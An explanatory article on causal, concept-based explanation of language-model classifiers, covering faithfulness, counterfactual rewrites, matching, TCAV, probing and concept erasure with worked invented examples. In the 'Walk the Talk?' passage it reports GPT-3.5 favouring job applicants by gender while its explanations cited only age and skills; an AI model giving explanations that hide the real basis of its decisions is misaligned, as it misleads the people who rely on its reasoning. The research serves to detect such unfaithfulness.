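# Concept-based explanation of language model classifiers and the limits of causal discovery

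## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of concepts, which are features of the input that a person can name and that take values. The approach is a branch of explainability research, which tries to find out why a model with millions or billions of numerical weights gave a particular answer. For text, the model is usually a classifier. An LLM classifier is a language model, prompted with instructions or fine-tuned on labelled examples, that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "migraine", "sinusitis" or "influenza" for a patient's account of an illness. In the patient's account, one concept might be fever, with the values "present" and "absent". A concept-based explanation of one diagnosis might be that mentioning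 light sensitivity raised the probability of "migraine" by 40 percentage points and mentioning fever lowered it by 10.

A concept-based explanation, taken literally, is a claim about cause and effect, and it can be wrong. Since at least 2019, researchers have used causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to define what such claims mean and to check them. Some have also tried to learn a whole graph of causes and effects for a classifier using causal discovery, a family of algorithms that infer such graphs from data.

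### Words or concepts

Much of the earlier work explains a classifier in terms of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a language model's input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to score each token's importance. One can delete or mask the token and measure how much the output changes, or compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's numerical representation. One can also fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the one being explained, or average the token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.

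These methods can give quite different results. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares three of them on sentiment classification. Integrated Gradients, a sensitivity method, gave high scores to "wonderful" and "engaging" in a positive review. Attention Rollout, which follows the model's attention weights, often scored punctuation and other structural tokens highly. SHAP, which averages over combinations of words, highlighted sentiment words but with considerable noise.

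Even a clean set of token scores is hard to use on a long text. The synthetic medical posts in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanation methods (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), average about 310 words, so a reader would face several hundred scores per post. A post can also convey a symptom without any single word naming it, as when a patient reports light sensitivity by writing that they have kept the curtains drawn since Monday. Calderon and Reichart (2024) argue in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that scores for a few concepts are easier for a reader to take in. Concept scores also make it easier to describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, because the same concept recurs in texts that share few words.

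The kind of explanation people need depends on the decision at hand. Calderon and Reichart expect physicians and people affected by a decision to want a local explanation, which covers a single text, and scientists and business managers to mostly want a global one, which covers the whole set of texts. A lender that screens credit applications in the United States must comply with a law against discrimination, so it needs to know whether an applicant's gender affected the decision through any combination of pronouns, first names and job histories. Developers are most interested in the network's internal parts. When Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on interpretability, they found that researchers outside language technology rarely explained internal components.

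A person or program has to draw up the list of concepts, and a concept-based explanation cannot include an influence that is missing from that list.

### A convincing explanation can be false

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* rates Integrated Gradients as the clearest and most intuitive of its three methods. This rating concerns plausibility and doesn't show whether a word such as "wonderful" influenced the classifier's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model's answer was correct.

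It is easy to build a system that gives plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. For example, one can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and have it produce a justification for each label. The justifications will sound right because the generator learned from ones that did, but nothing ties them to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for how the model reached its prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that setting.

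Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model decided would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier decided. Sun therefore treats utility to the user as a third quality, separate from the other two.

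An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful one. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. Faithfulness is always judged against the model, so if a classifier relies on a spurious cue, a faithful explanation must include that cue.

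"Faithfulness" has a second, unrelated technical meaning in causal discovery. There, the faithfulness condition is the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph. We use "explanation faithfulness" for the quality that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

### Interventions, confounders and mediators

Asking what caused a model's output means asking what would have happened if something had been different. The usual framework for such questions is the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the disease data of Toker and colleagues, for example, a program randomly picks a disease, then sets each symptom based on the disease and noise, and a language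 model (GPT-4o) writes up the symptoms as a forum post. The disease and symptoms affect the classifier's prediction only through the post.

An intervention, written do(C = c), sets the variable C to the value c regardless of its usual causes, and the variables downstream of it in the graph respond. This differs from selecting the cases in which C happens to equal c. Selecting posts that mention a headache also selects for migraine, and so for migraine's other symptoms, whereas intervening to set headache to "present" leaves the disease unchanged.

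The disease is a confounder here because it causes both the concept under study and the outcome. It produces the headache and also affects the classifier's prediction through other symptoms, so headache and prediction are correlated whether or not the headache affects the prediction. A mediator lies on the causal path from the concept to the outcome. In the job-application data of Toker and colleagues, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect what the applicant writes. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, give the working rule: confounders are kept fixed, while mediators are allowed to change when measuring the concept's total effect and kept fixed when measuring only its direct effect.

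A counterfactual text is a version of a document in which an intervention has changed the value of one concept and left everything that does not depend on that concept unchanged.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used this language to define the effect of a concept on a classifier. Their classifiers worked on images, but the definition carries over to text. Write f(X) for the classifier's output on a text X, usually a list of probabilities, one per label. For a change of concept C from value c to value c′,

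CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

where E is the average over all the texts that the data-generating process could produce. This is a global quantity. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, define the individual version for one actual text x:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

Here u stands for the circumstances behind x, such as the particular diner, evening and meal. We can't repeat the evening with a politer waiter, so in practice we obtain a counterfactual text x′ and compute f(x′) − f(x). Abraham and colleagues paid people to write such texts. Their toy example starts from "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and makes the waiter friendly. If a classifier gave the original a 0.10 probability of five stars and the edited version 0.55 (both figures are made up), the ICaCE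 of the service concept on that label would be 0.45.

Averaging the ICaCE over many texts estimates the CaCE, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out. A concept that raises the probability by 0.3 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half has a CaCE of zero, even though it affects the classifier's output on every text.

### The headache example

In an invented example, a classifier receives 200 patients' posts and outputs "migraine" exactly when a post mentions light sensitivity, which half of them do. Headache appears in 90% of the posts that mention light sensitivity and in 30% of those that don't. Both symptoms come from the patient's illness, and neither causes the other.

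| | Light sensitivity present (output "migraine") | Light sensitivity absent (another label) | Share labelled "migraine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache present | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Headache absent | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |

Someone who sees only the posts and the labels will conclude that headache has a large effect on the label, and a doctor would find that explanation entirely plausible. The difference of averages, an explanation method that Abraham and colleagues call CONEXP, is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. A rule that labels a post "migraine" whenever it mentions a headache would agree with the classifier on 160 of the 200 posts.

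Adding or removing the headache in a post, with the rest unchanged, does not change the label in any of the 200 cases. So the ICaCE of headache is zero for every post, and its CaCE is also zero, while the CaCE of light sensitivity on "migraine" is 1.

Goyal and colleagues produced a similar situation with a real network. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, and the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that measures a concept's importance from a network's internal activations, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. It had given colour a score of zero when the colours were evenly balanced, so the correlation in the data probably caused the high score.

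From this, Gat and colleagues derive a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness, which says that a method should rank one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger CaCE. They prove that no method that uses only observed data can meet this requirement in general. For any data-generating process, they construct a near-copy with one extra hidden confounder. The observed texts look the same under both, but for a suitably chosen classifier the true order of two effects is reversed. The method returns the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Their theorem also shows that methods that approximate counterfactual texts meet the requirement, assuming the approximations give, on average, the same prediction as the real intervention. Whether actual rewrites satisfy this assumption has to be measured.

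The headache example assumes that neither symptom causes the other. Suppose instead that headaches cause light sensitivity, that the two have no common cause, and that the 200 posts are the same as before. Giving every patient a headache would then make 75% of them light-sensitive, and preventing all headaches would reduce that share to 12.5%. The total CaCE of headache becomes 0.625, although the direct effect is still zero and the classifier has not changed. A CaCE therefore depends on both the classifier and the process that generates the texts, so anyone who reports one should also give the causal graph.

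### Three graphs that people call causal

The data-generating graph runs from concepts in the world to a text and its label. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from two other kinds of graph that language model researchers also call causal graphs. In a component graph, the nodes are parts of the network, such as attention heads or activation features, and the arrows show which parts affect which others when the network runs. In a concept graph, the nodes are concepts and the model's prediction, and the graph summarizes how the model reaches its prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues propose a version that runs from the text, through the concepts as the model perceives them, to the prediction.

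Evidence for a data-generating graph comes from medicine or social science, and it tells us little about any classifier. Toker and colleagues, for example, adapted one of their graphs from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota. In the disease data, the arrow runs from migraine to headache, but a classifier has to infer a disease from the reported symptoms. Medical proof that migraine causes headaches does not show that a particular classifier uses reported headaches, and the one in the invented example does not.

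Researchers can study a component graph by intervening on the network itself, for example by overwriting the activity of one attention head and watching the output. If the label flips, the head affects the label, but this does not show which symptom the head responds to, or whether it responds to anything with a name. Evidence about concepts does not determine the structure of the components either. CaCE and ICaCE depend only on outputs, so two networks that give the same output on every text have identical causal concept effects. Yet one may contain a unit that tracks light sensitivity, while the other has no such unit and adds up hundreds of weak verbal cues.

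A concept graph is the most open to confusion, because it is usually learned from a table that lists the concepts found in each text and the label the model gave. The table reflects both how patients fall ill and write about it and how the model decides. From the 200 invented posts, an algorithm could reasonably connect headache with light sensitivity. That connection would be correct about the patients but would not describe any step in the classifier's decision.

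## How can a concept's effect be estimated by changing or comparing texts?

Anyone who can run a classifier can estimate a concept's causal effect on its output without seeing its weights. Most users of commercial language models can run the model but can't see its weights. The estimate requires a list of concepts, texts annotated with each concept's value, and a way to work out how the output would change if one value were different.

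### Choosing concepts and annotating texts

Experts can write the list of concepts. Abraham and colleagues used food, service, ambiance and noise for restaurant reviews, and a clinician could list symptoms. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) argue in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* that a list written in advance can bias the analysis towards what the researchers already expected, so they have a language model propose the concepts instead.

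Calderon and colleagues mostly study LLM judges, which are language models that read a question and two responses and pick the better one. A judge is therefore a classifier with two labels. Developers use judges to evaluate and train other models. For each subject area, the researchers give Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of chosen and rejected responses to similar questions and ask which concepts might explain the choices. Using batches discourages concepts that fit only one example. The researchers then merge duplicate concepts, such as "relevancy" and "relevance to user query", and have the model define what high and low scores on each concept mean. The same procedure would work for a diagnosis classifier, with posts labelled "migraine" compared with posts labelled "sinusitis".

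Automated discovery can find concepts that few researchers would have listed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) covers more than 27,000 pairs of responses and three LLM judges. One of its findings is a bias against legal guidance that recommends active steps such as calling the police. The paper does not settle how best to balance concepts that people can interpret against concepts that predict the judge's choices well.

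A language model's proposals are guesses about what separates the two groups of texts, and they can miss real influences. Calderon and colleagues note that LLM judges give inconsistent answers in 10% to 30% of cases when the order of the two responses is swapped. Position affects these judges, but it is not a feature of either response, so a model comparing their content is unlikely to propose it.

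The language model then annotates the responses. In one version of the method, it chooses which response does better on each concept, coded as 1 or −1, with 0 for a tie. In another, it scores each response from 1 to 7 and takes the difference. To check the model's annotations, Calderon and colleagues had six people annotate 400 concepts each. Gat and colleagues found that their method worked about as well with ChatGPT's annotations as with people's. Some values are hard for anyone to recover. Toker and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of facts to include in each synthetic job application, but human readers could find or infer only 84.7% of them.

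### Fitting a regression

With the annotations in hand, Calderon and colleagues fit a logistic regression that imitates the judge:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … )))

Here x₁ is the annotated value of the first concept and β₁ is its weight. Each weight is the sum of a part shared by all subject areas and a part specific to one of them, so "concealment" can count heavily in questions about safety and hardly at all in questions about recipes. Training penalizes non-zero weights, which keeps the explanation short. The explanation of a judge gives the percentage change in the predicted probability when a concept's value rises by one and the others stay fixed. For example, a weight of 0.4 raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.60, a gain of 20%.

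That figure describes the regression, which is a surrogate for the judges. To test whether the top-ranked concepts matter to the judges, Calderon and colleagues told language models to write responses that scored well on those concepts. The judges consistently preferred these responses to others. Calderon and colleagues call tests of this kind indirect evidence of explanation faithfulness, which seems right because the test changes several concepts at once, and a response written to be clearer may also be longer or more polite.

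A regression can separate correlated concepts only if they are all on the list and the annotations are accurate. In the earlier example of the 200 invented patients' posts, only light sensitivity affects the label. If light sensitivity is missing from the list, the regression attributes its effect to headache.

Annotation errors cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the annotator misses light sensitivity in a fifth of the posts that convey it, perhaps because the patient only mentions drawn curtains. This leaves 120 posts marked as having no light sensitivity. Of the 48 that mention a headache, the classifier labels 18 "migraine" (37.5%). Of the 72 that don't, it labels 2 "migraine" (3%). Headache still appears to affect the label after accounting for the annotated light sensitivity, although the classifier ignores headache.

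### Rewriting the text

A more direct approach is to change one concept in the text and run the classifier again. Gat and colleagues use a language model to do the rewriting. This protects against gaps in the list of concepts. For example, removing the headache from one of the invented posts leaves the label unchanged even if nobody listed light sensitivity, as long as the rewrite keeps the light sensitivity.

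The data-generating graph determines what else the rewriter should leave unchanged. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both coughs and loss of taste, another causes sore throats, and a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. Stopping the cough would not restore the patient's taste, but it might cure the sore throat. They treat loss of taste as a confounder and sore throat as a mediator.

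Their prompt names the concept to change and lists the confounders to hold fixed. For the total effect of the cough, the prompt can add that the sore throat may change as a result. For the direct effect, the prompt also lists the sore throat as something to hold fixed.

The choice can make a large difference. For example, an invented classifier starts with a probability of 0.10 for a disease and adds 0.30 if the post mentions a cough, 0.20 for a sore throat and 0.30 for loss of taste. The patient's post mentions all three, so it scores 0.90.

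| What the rewriter removes | New probability | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cough only | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| The cough and the sore throat it caused | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| The cough, the sore throat and the loss of taste | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The direct effect of removing the cough is −0.30, and the total effect is −0.50. An estimate of −0.80 is wrong because it includes the effect of the loss of taste. A language model could easily make this mistake if it treats the three symptoms as a single unit.

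Even with a perfect prompt, the rewriter has to guess some things. The patient's sore throat may come from the cough or from the other disease, and the rewriter can't tell which from the post. Toker and colleagues think this guessing is the basic weakness of rewriting, because a language model edits according to its own general assumptions, which may differ from the process that produced the texts.

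Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on their synthetic job applications, where the reference effects were total effects. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to change one concept and keep everything else the same worked worst, as one would expect, since that instruction targets a direct effect. The prompt that performed best listed all the concepts, with a warning that some were causally linked to the target and might need adjusting. (They call this prompt "Fix All", although its printed wording doesn't tell the model to fix anything.) They write that a different prompt did best, the one that spells out which concepts are confounders and which are mediators. Their table puts that prompt third, although the differences are small. So the experiment gives some support to letting linked concepts change, but it doesn't show that explaining each concept's causal role helps further.

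*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) makes the simplifying assumption that each concept can change without affecting the others, which amounts to measuring direct effects. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept the ages and skills the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations cited age, traits and skills but never mentioned gender.

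For larger datasets, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in each question, suggest other plausible values and write the edits. It also writes versions from which a reader can't tell the concept's value. They run each version several times, because the answers of the model being explained vary, and measure the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel out, but it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

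Because repeated runs take a lot of compute, the method also fits a statistical model that pools information across questions. The pooling assumes that concepts in the same category, such as demographics, have effects of similar size. If a concept's effect is unusually large for its category, the pooling will tend to understate it.

Language models asked to change one concept in a text also change features that researchers haven't listed. For a dataset of political tweets, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a tweet about feminism as if a teenage girl had written it, and the result began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When they then asked it to make the writer a farmer, it moved the incident in the tweet to the fields. If a classifier's output changes after such an edit, the cause may be the implied age or job, or it may be the slang or the setting. The teenage version is also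 a caricature, so the classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats tweets by real teenagers.

A partial remedy is to train small models to predict the value of each concept, then use them to discard any rewrite that changes a concept meant to stay fixed. Gat and colleagues do this when they prepare training data for their matching method. The check can only catch changes in listed concepts. Gat and colleagues also found that averaging over several rewrites of each text makes the estimates more accurate. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that every rewrite shares, such as making the teenager say "OMG".

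Some researchers instead rewrite texts to find a small edit that flips the label. In *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023) give a language model a text and the classifier's label, and ask which hidden features, such as tone or ambiguity, led to that label. The model then identifies the words associated with those features and edits some of them to change the label.

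There was a trade-off between flipping the label and preserving the content. On news articles, GPT-4 flipped 84.8% of the labels, and its edits had an average similarity to the originals of 0.63. The older text-davinci-003 flipped only 37.2%, with a similarity of 0.88. The prompt allowed edits to change the meaning, so a flipped label shows that the edit as a whole was enough to change the classifier's output. It doesn't show which concept was responsible, or that the features the language model named contributed to the change.

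### Finding a similar text

Rewriting takes a call to a language model for every text and every change of concept. This can be slow and costly, and privacy rules may forbid sending medical records to an outside company. Matching uses an existing text in place of the rewrite, and Gat and colleagues report that it is up to 1,000 times faster. To estimate the effect of changing concept C from c to c′ in a text x, one searches a collection for the most similar text in which C already has the value c′:

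m(x) = the text x′ with C = c′ that maximizes s(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here φ is an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and s measures how similar two embeddings are. The estimated effect is f(m(x)) − f(x), often averaged over several close matches.

The matched texts are as natural as the collection they come from, but they may differ from x in many ways besides C. In the invented posts, 90 mention both headache and light sensitivity. Only 10 mention light sensitivity without headache, so only these 10 are good matches for the 90. If the search picks from the 70 posts that mention neither symptom, the label changes, and the change is attributed to headache even though light sensitivity is also missing.

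The estimate therefore depends largely on how similarity is defined. Toker and colleagues tried general-purpose encoders, which are trained on large collections of text but not on the task itself. These encoders may pair two posts because both patients are teachers who write in short sentences, even though their symptoms differ.

They also tried an encoder fine-tuned to predict the same label as the classifier. Its embeddings should emphasize whatever matters for the task, and it gave the most accurate explanations in their benchmark. But the encoder may match texts on the outcome itself. For a two-star review that complains about a rude waiter, it may find another two-star review in which the waiter was friendly and the food was terrible. The classifier gives both reviews two stars, so the service appears to have no effect. This may be why an encoder fine-tuned on star ratings did worse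 than an untuned one when Gat and colleagues tested both on restaurant reviews.

Another option is to predict every concept's value and look for a text that matches on all of them except C. This makes the comparison easy to inspect, but good matches are scarce. Seven other concepts with three values each have 2,187 possible combinations, while Toker and colleagues give each explanation method about 500 texts. They allow one mismatch if no exact match exists. In a second version, they compare the predicted probabilities of all the concept values, so that texts that almost match still count as similar.

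Matching on every other concept also holds the mediators fixed. In the job applications, comparing a man with a woman who has the same education and experience gives a result closer to the direct effect of gender than to its total effect. Concepts missing from the list can also bias the estimate, because the two texts may differ on them.

### Teaching an encoder what a good match is

Gat and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use a language model to write counterfactuals during training, and an encoder learns from these which texts make good matches. After training, explaining a new text requires only a search. They train a separate encoder for each concept, using four kinds of text. Their example again starts from "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and the aim is to change the service to positive.

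| Kind of text | Example | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Only the service has changed |
| Valid match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | A different review with good service and the same values for the other concepts |
| Misspecified counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | The edit removed the decor and left the service alone |
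| Misspecified match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | A different review with different values for the other concepts |

ChatGPT writes up to ten counterfactuals for each training text, as well as the misspecified ones. Small concept predictors sort the existing reviews into valid and misspecified matches. The encoder then learns from pairs of these sets, with one set treated as positive and the other as negative. For a text x, the loss for each pair is

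L = −log( A₊ / (A₊ + A₋) )

where A₊ is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the positive texts, s is each text's similarity to x, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar texts. A₋ is the same sum over the negative texts. The loss falls as the positive texts move closer to x and the negative ones move away. Four sets give six pairs, and together they teach the encoder to rank counterfactuals first, then valid matches, then misspecified counterfactuals, and misspecified matches last.

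Gat and colleagues removed parts of this design one at a time to see which mattered. Every version did about equally well when the candidates were ordinary reviews, but the versions differed when they added misspecified counterfactuals. Encoders trained without such texts as negative examples often selected them over valid matches, probably because misspecified counterfactuals share so much wording with the original.

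The collection of candidates mattered more than these details. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the encoder usually found them, and its error fell by about 80%. In practice, such texts are rarely available. Averaging several matches also helped. For one of the classifiers, the error fell up to about 20 matches, then rose as worse matches were included, and at 100 it was back to its level with a single match.

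Any mistake in the causal graph also affects the encoder, because the graph determines which training examples count as misspecified. If the graph for the patient's post left out the arrow from cough to sore throat, a rewrite that removed both symptoms would count as an error, and the encoder would learn to avoid the texts that show the cough's total effect. Gat and colleagues expect domain experts to draw the graph for now and think the process will gradually become more automatic.

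## How are concepts read from a model's internal activations, and when does the reading mislead?

Anyone with access to a classifier's weights can study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. The activations at a given layer form a vector h, and the rest of the network, F, turns h into a score for each label. Researchers can alter h directly and run F on the result, which lets them change a concept, such as the writer's occupation, without rewriting the text.

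Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is stronger in texts whose vectors lie further along it.

### A direction for a known concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Their experiments used images, but the method works the same way for text. The user collects examples that contain a concept, such as posts that mention a headache, and a set of random examples. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v at right angles to that surface, on the headache side, is the concept activation vector. TCAV then measures how the score for label k responds to a small step along v:

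S(x) = ∇F_k(h) · v

where ∇F_k is the gradient of the label's score. The TCAV score is the share of texts with label k for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of examples produces some vector, even if the examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector with different random examples, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

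This check guards against noise but not correlation. In the 200 invented posts, 75% of those that mention a headache also mention light sensitivity, compared with 12.5% of the others. A linear classifier looking for headache posts can use light sensitivity as an extra clue, which tilts v towards light sensitivity. Suppose h contains one number for each symptom and v = (0.98, 0.20), with headache first. The classifier being explained uses only light sensitivity, so a step along v slightly raises the "migraine" score for every post. TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), so this slight tilt is enough to give headache the maximum score of 1.0. This may be why Goyal and colleagues got a TCAV score of 1.0 for colour in a network that ignored colour.

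TCAV can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd. Adding a concept raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so a score based on small steps in one direction may not detect the concept's effect.

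### Readable but unused

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by erasing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the network then performed. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words.

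The experiment used BERT, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. A control run removed the same number of directions as the main run, but at random.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
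| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property harmed predictions.

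"Unused" applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The table covers words that BERT could see. When the researchers hid the words, as happens in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for erasing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. In a second control, the researchers restored the erased property and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had removed other features too. The comparison with random removal gives only weak support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words.

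### Erasing with the smallest possible change

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probing with a single formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. So erasing headache, as far as linear predictors are concerned, means giving posts with and without a headache the same average activation. The formula makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

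r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the formula removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. By contrast, Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions for phrase starts. To erase a concept throughout a network, *LEACE* applies the formula to each layer in turn.

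Linear erasure can leave non-linear traces of the concept. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, so linear erasure may be enough in practice.

Even the smallest change that erases one concept can damage a correlated one. Suppose again that h contains a number for each symptom, 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that the classifier outputs "migraine" when the light-sensitivity number is above some threshold. Applying LEACE to headache sets the headache number to its average, 0.6, in every post. LEACE must also change the light-sensitivity number, because that number is higher on average in posts with a headache.

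| Symptoms in the post | Posts | Light-sensitivity number | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Headache only | 30 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.7 |
| Light sensitivity only | 10 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 70 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

On the original posts, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same labels. The classifier never used headache, so erasing headache should change no labels, and with a threshold of 0.5 it changes none. With a threshold of 0.8, erasing headache removes the label "migraine" from the 90 posts that mention both symptoms, so headache wrongly appears to matter a great deal.

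SPLINCE, shown in the last column, is a partial remedy. It erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label the same. If the task label is the classifier's own output, the 90 posts move back up to 0.9, and a threshold of 0.8 gives the right labels again. But some of the other numbers are now −0.7 and 1.9, even further from the values of 0 and 1 that the classifier normally receives. A real network is non-linear, and its response to such values may have little to do with how it processes ordinary texts.

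### Retraining the network to forget

Some methods erase a concept by adversarial training, in which one part of a system tries to predict the concept and another tries to prevent it. RLACE applies this idea to a linear eraser, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes. CausaLM, which Feder, Oved, Shalit and Reichart published in 2021, applies it to the language model itself. They continue training the model with a loss of the form

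L = L_language + L_control − λL_treated

L_language is the model's error on its usual language tasks. L_treated is its error in predicting the concept it should forget, and the minus sign rewards the model for making that error large. L_control is its error in predicting a confounder, which it should retain. In the headache example, headache is the treated concept and light sensitivity is the control. The researchers then train one classifier on the new representation and another on the original. The average difference between their predictions is the estimated effect of the concept.

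CausaLM addresses the damage to correlated concepts, but it protects only the concepts that someone has listed and labelled. It also compares two separately trained classifiers, so some of the difference between them may come from the retraining. Elazar and colleagues rejected adversarial training for their test because they wanted to study the original model. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training did not remove all of the information.

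### Sharing credit among discovered concepts

TCAV, LEACE and CausaLM all need labelled examples of each concept. Yeh and colleagues instead learn a small set of concept vectors from the activations. A small network R takes the strength of each concept in a text and tries to rebuild activations from which F gives the right label. The completeness of a set of concepts S is

η(S) = (A(S) − A₀) / (A − A₀)

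where A(S) is the best accuracy achievable from those concepts alone, A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing, and A is the accuracy of the original model. ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the m concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff:

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out concept i. The result is the average gain in completeness from adding concept i, across all possible orders of adding the concepts. The credits add up to the total completeness, and a concept that never improves completeness gets zero credit.

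In the headache example, headache alone predicts the label correctly in 160 of 200 posts. Random guessing gets half right, so the completeness of headache is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Light sensitivity alone has a completeness of 1, as do the two together. Headache therefore adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. ConceptSHAP averages these two values, so it would give headache a credit of 0.3 and light sensitivity 0.7, although headache's causal concept effect is zero.

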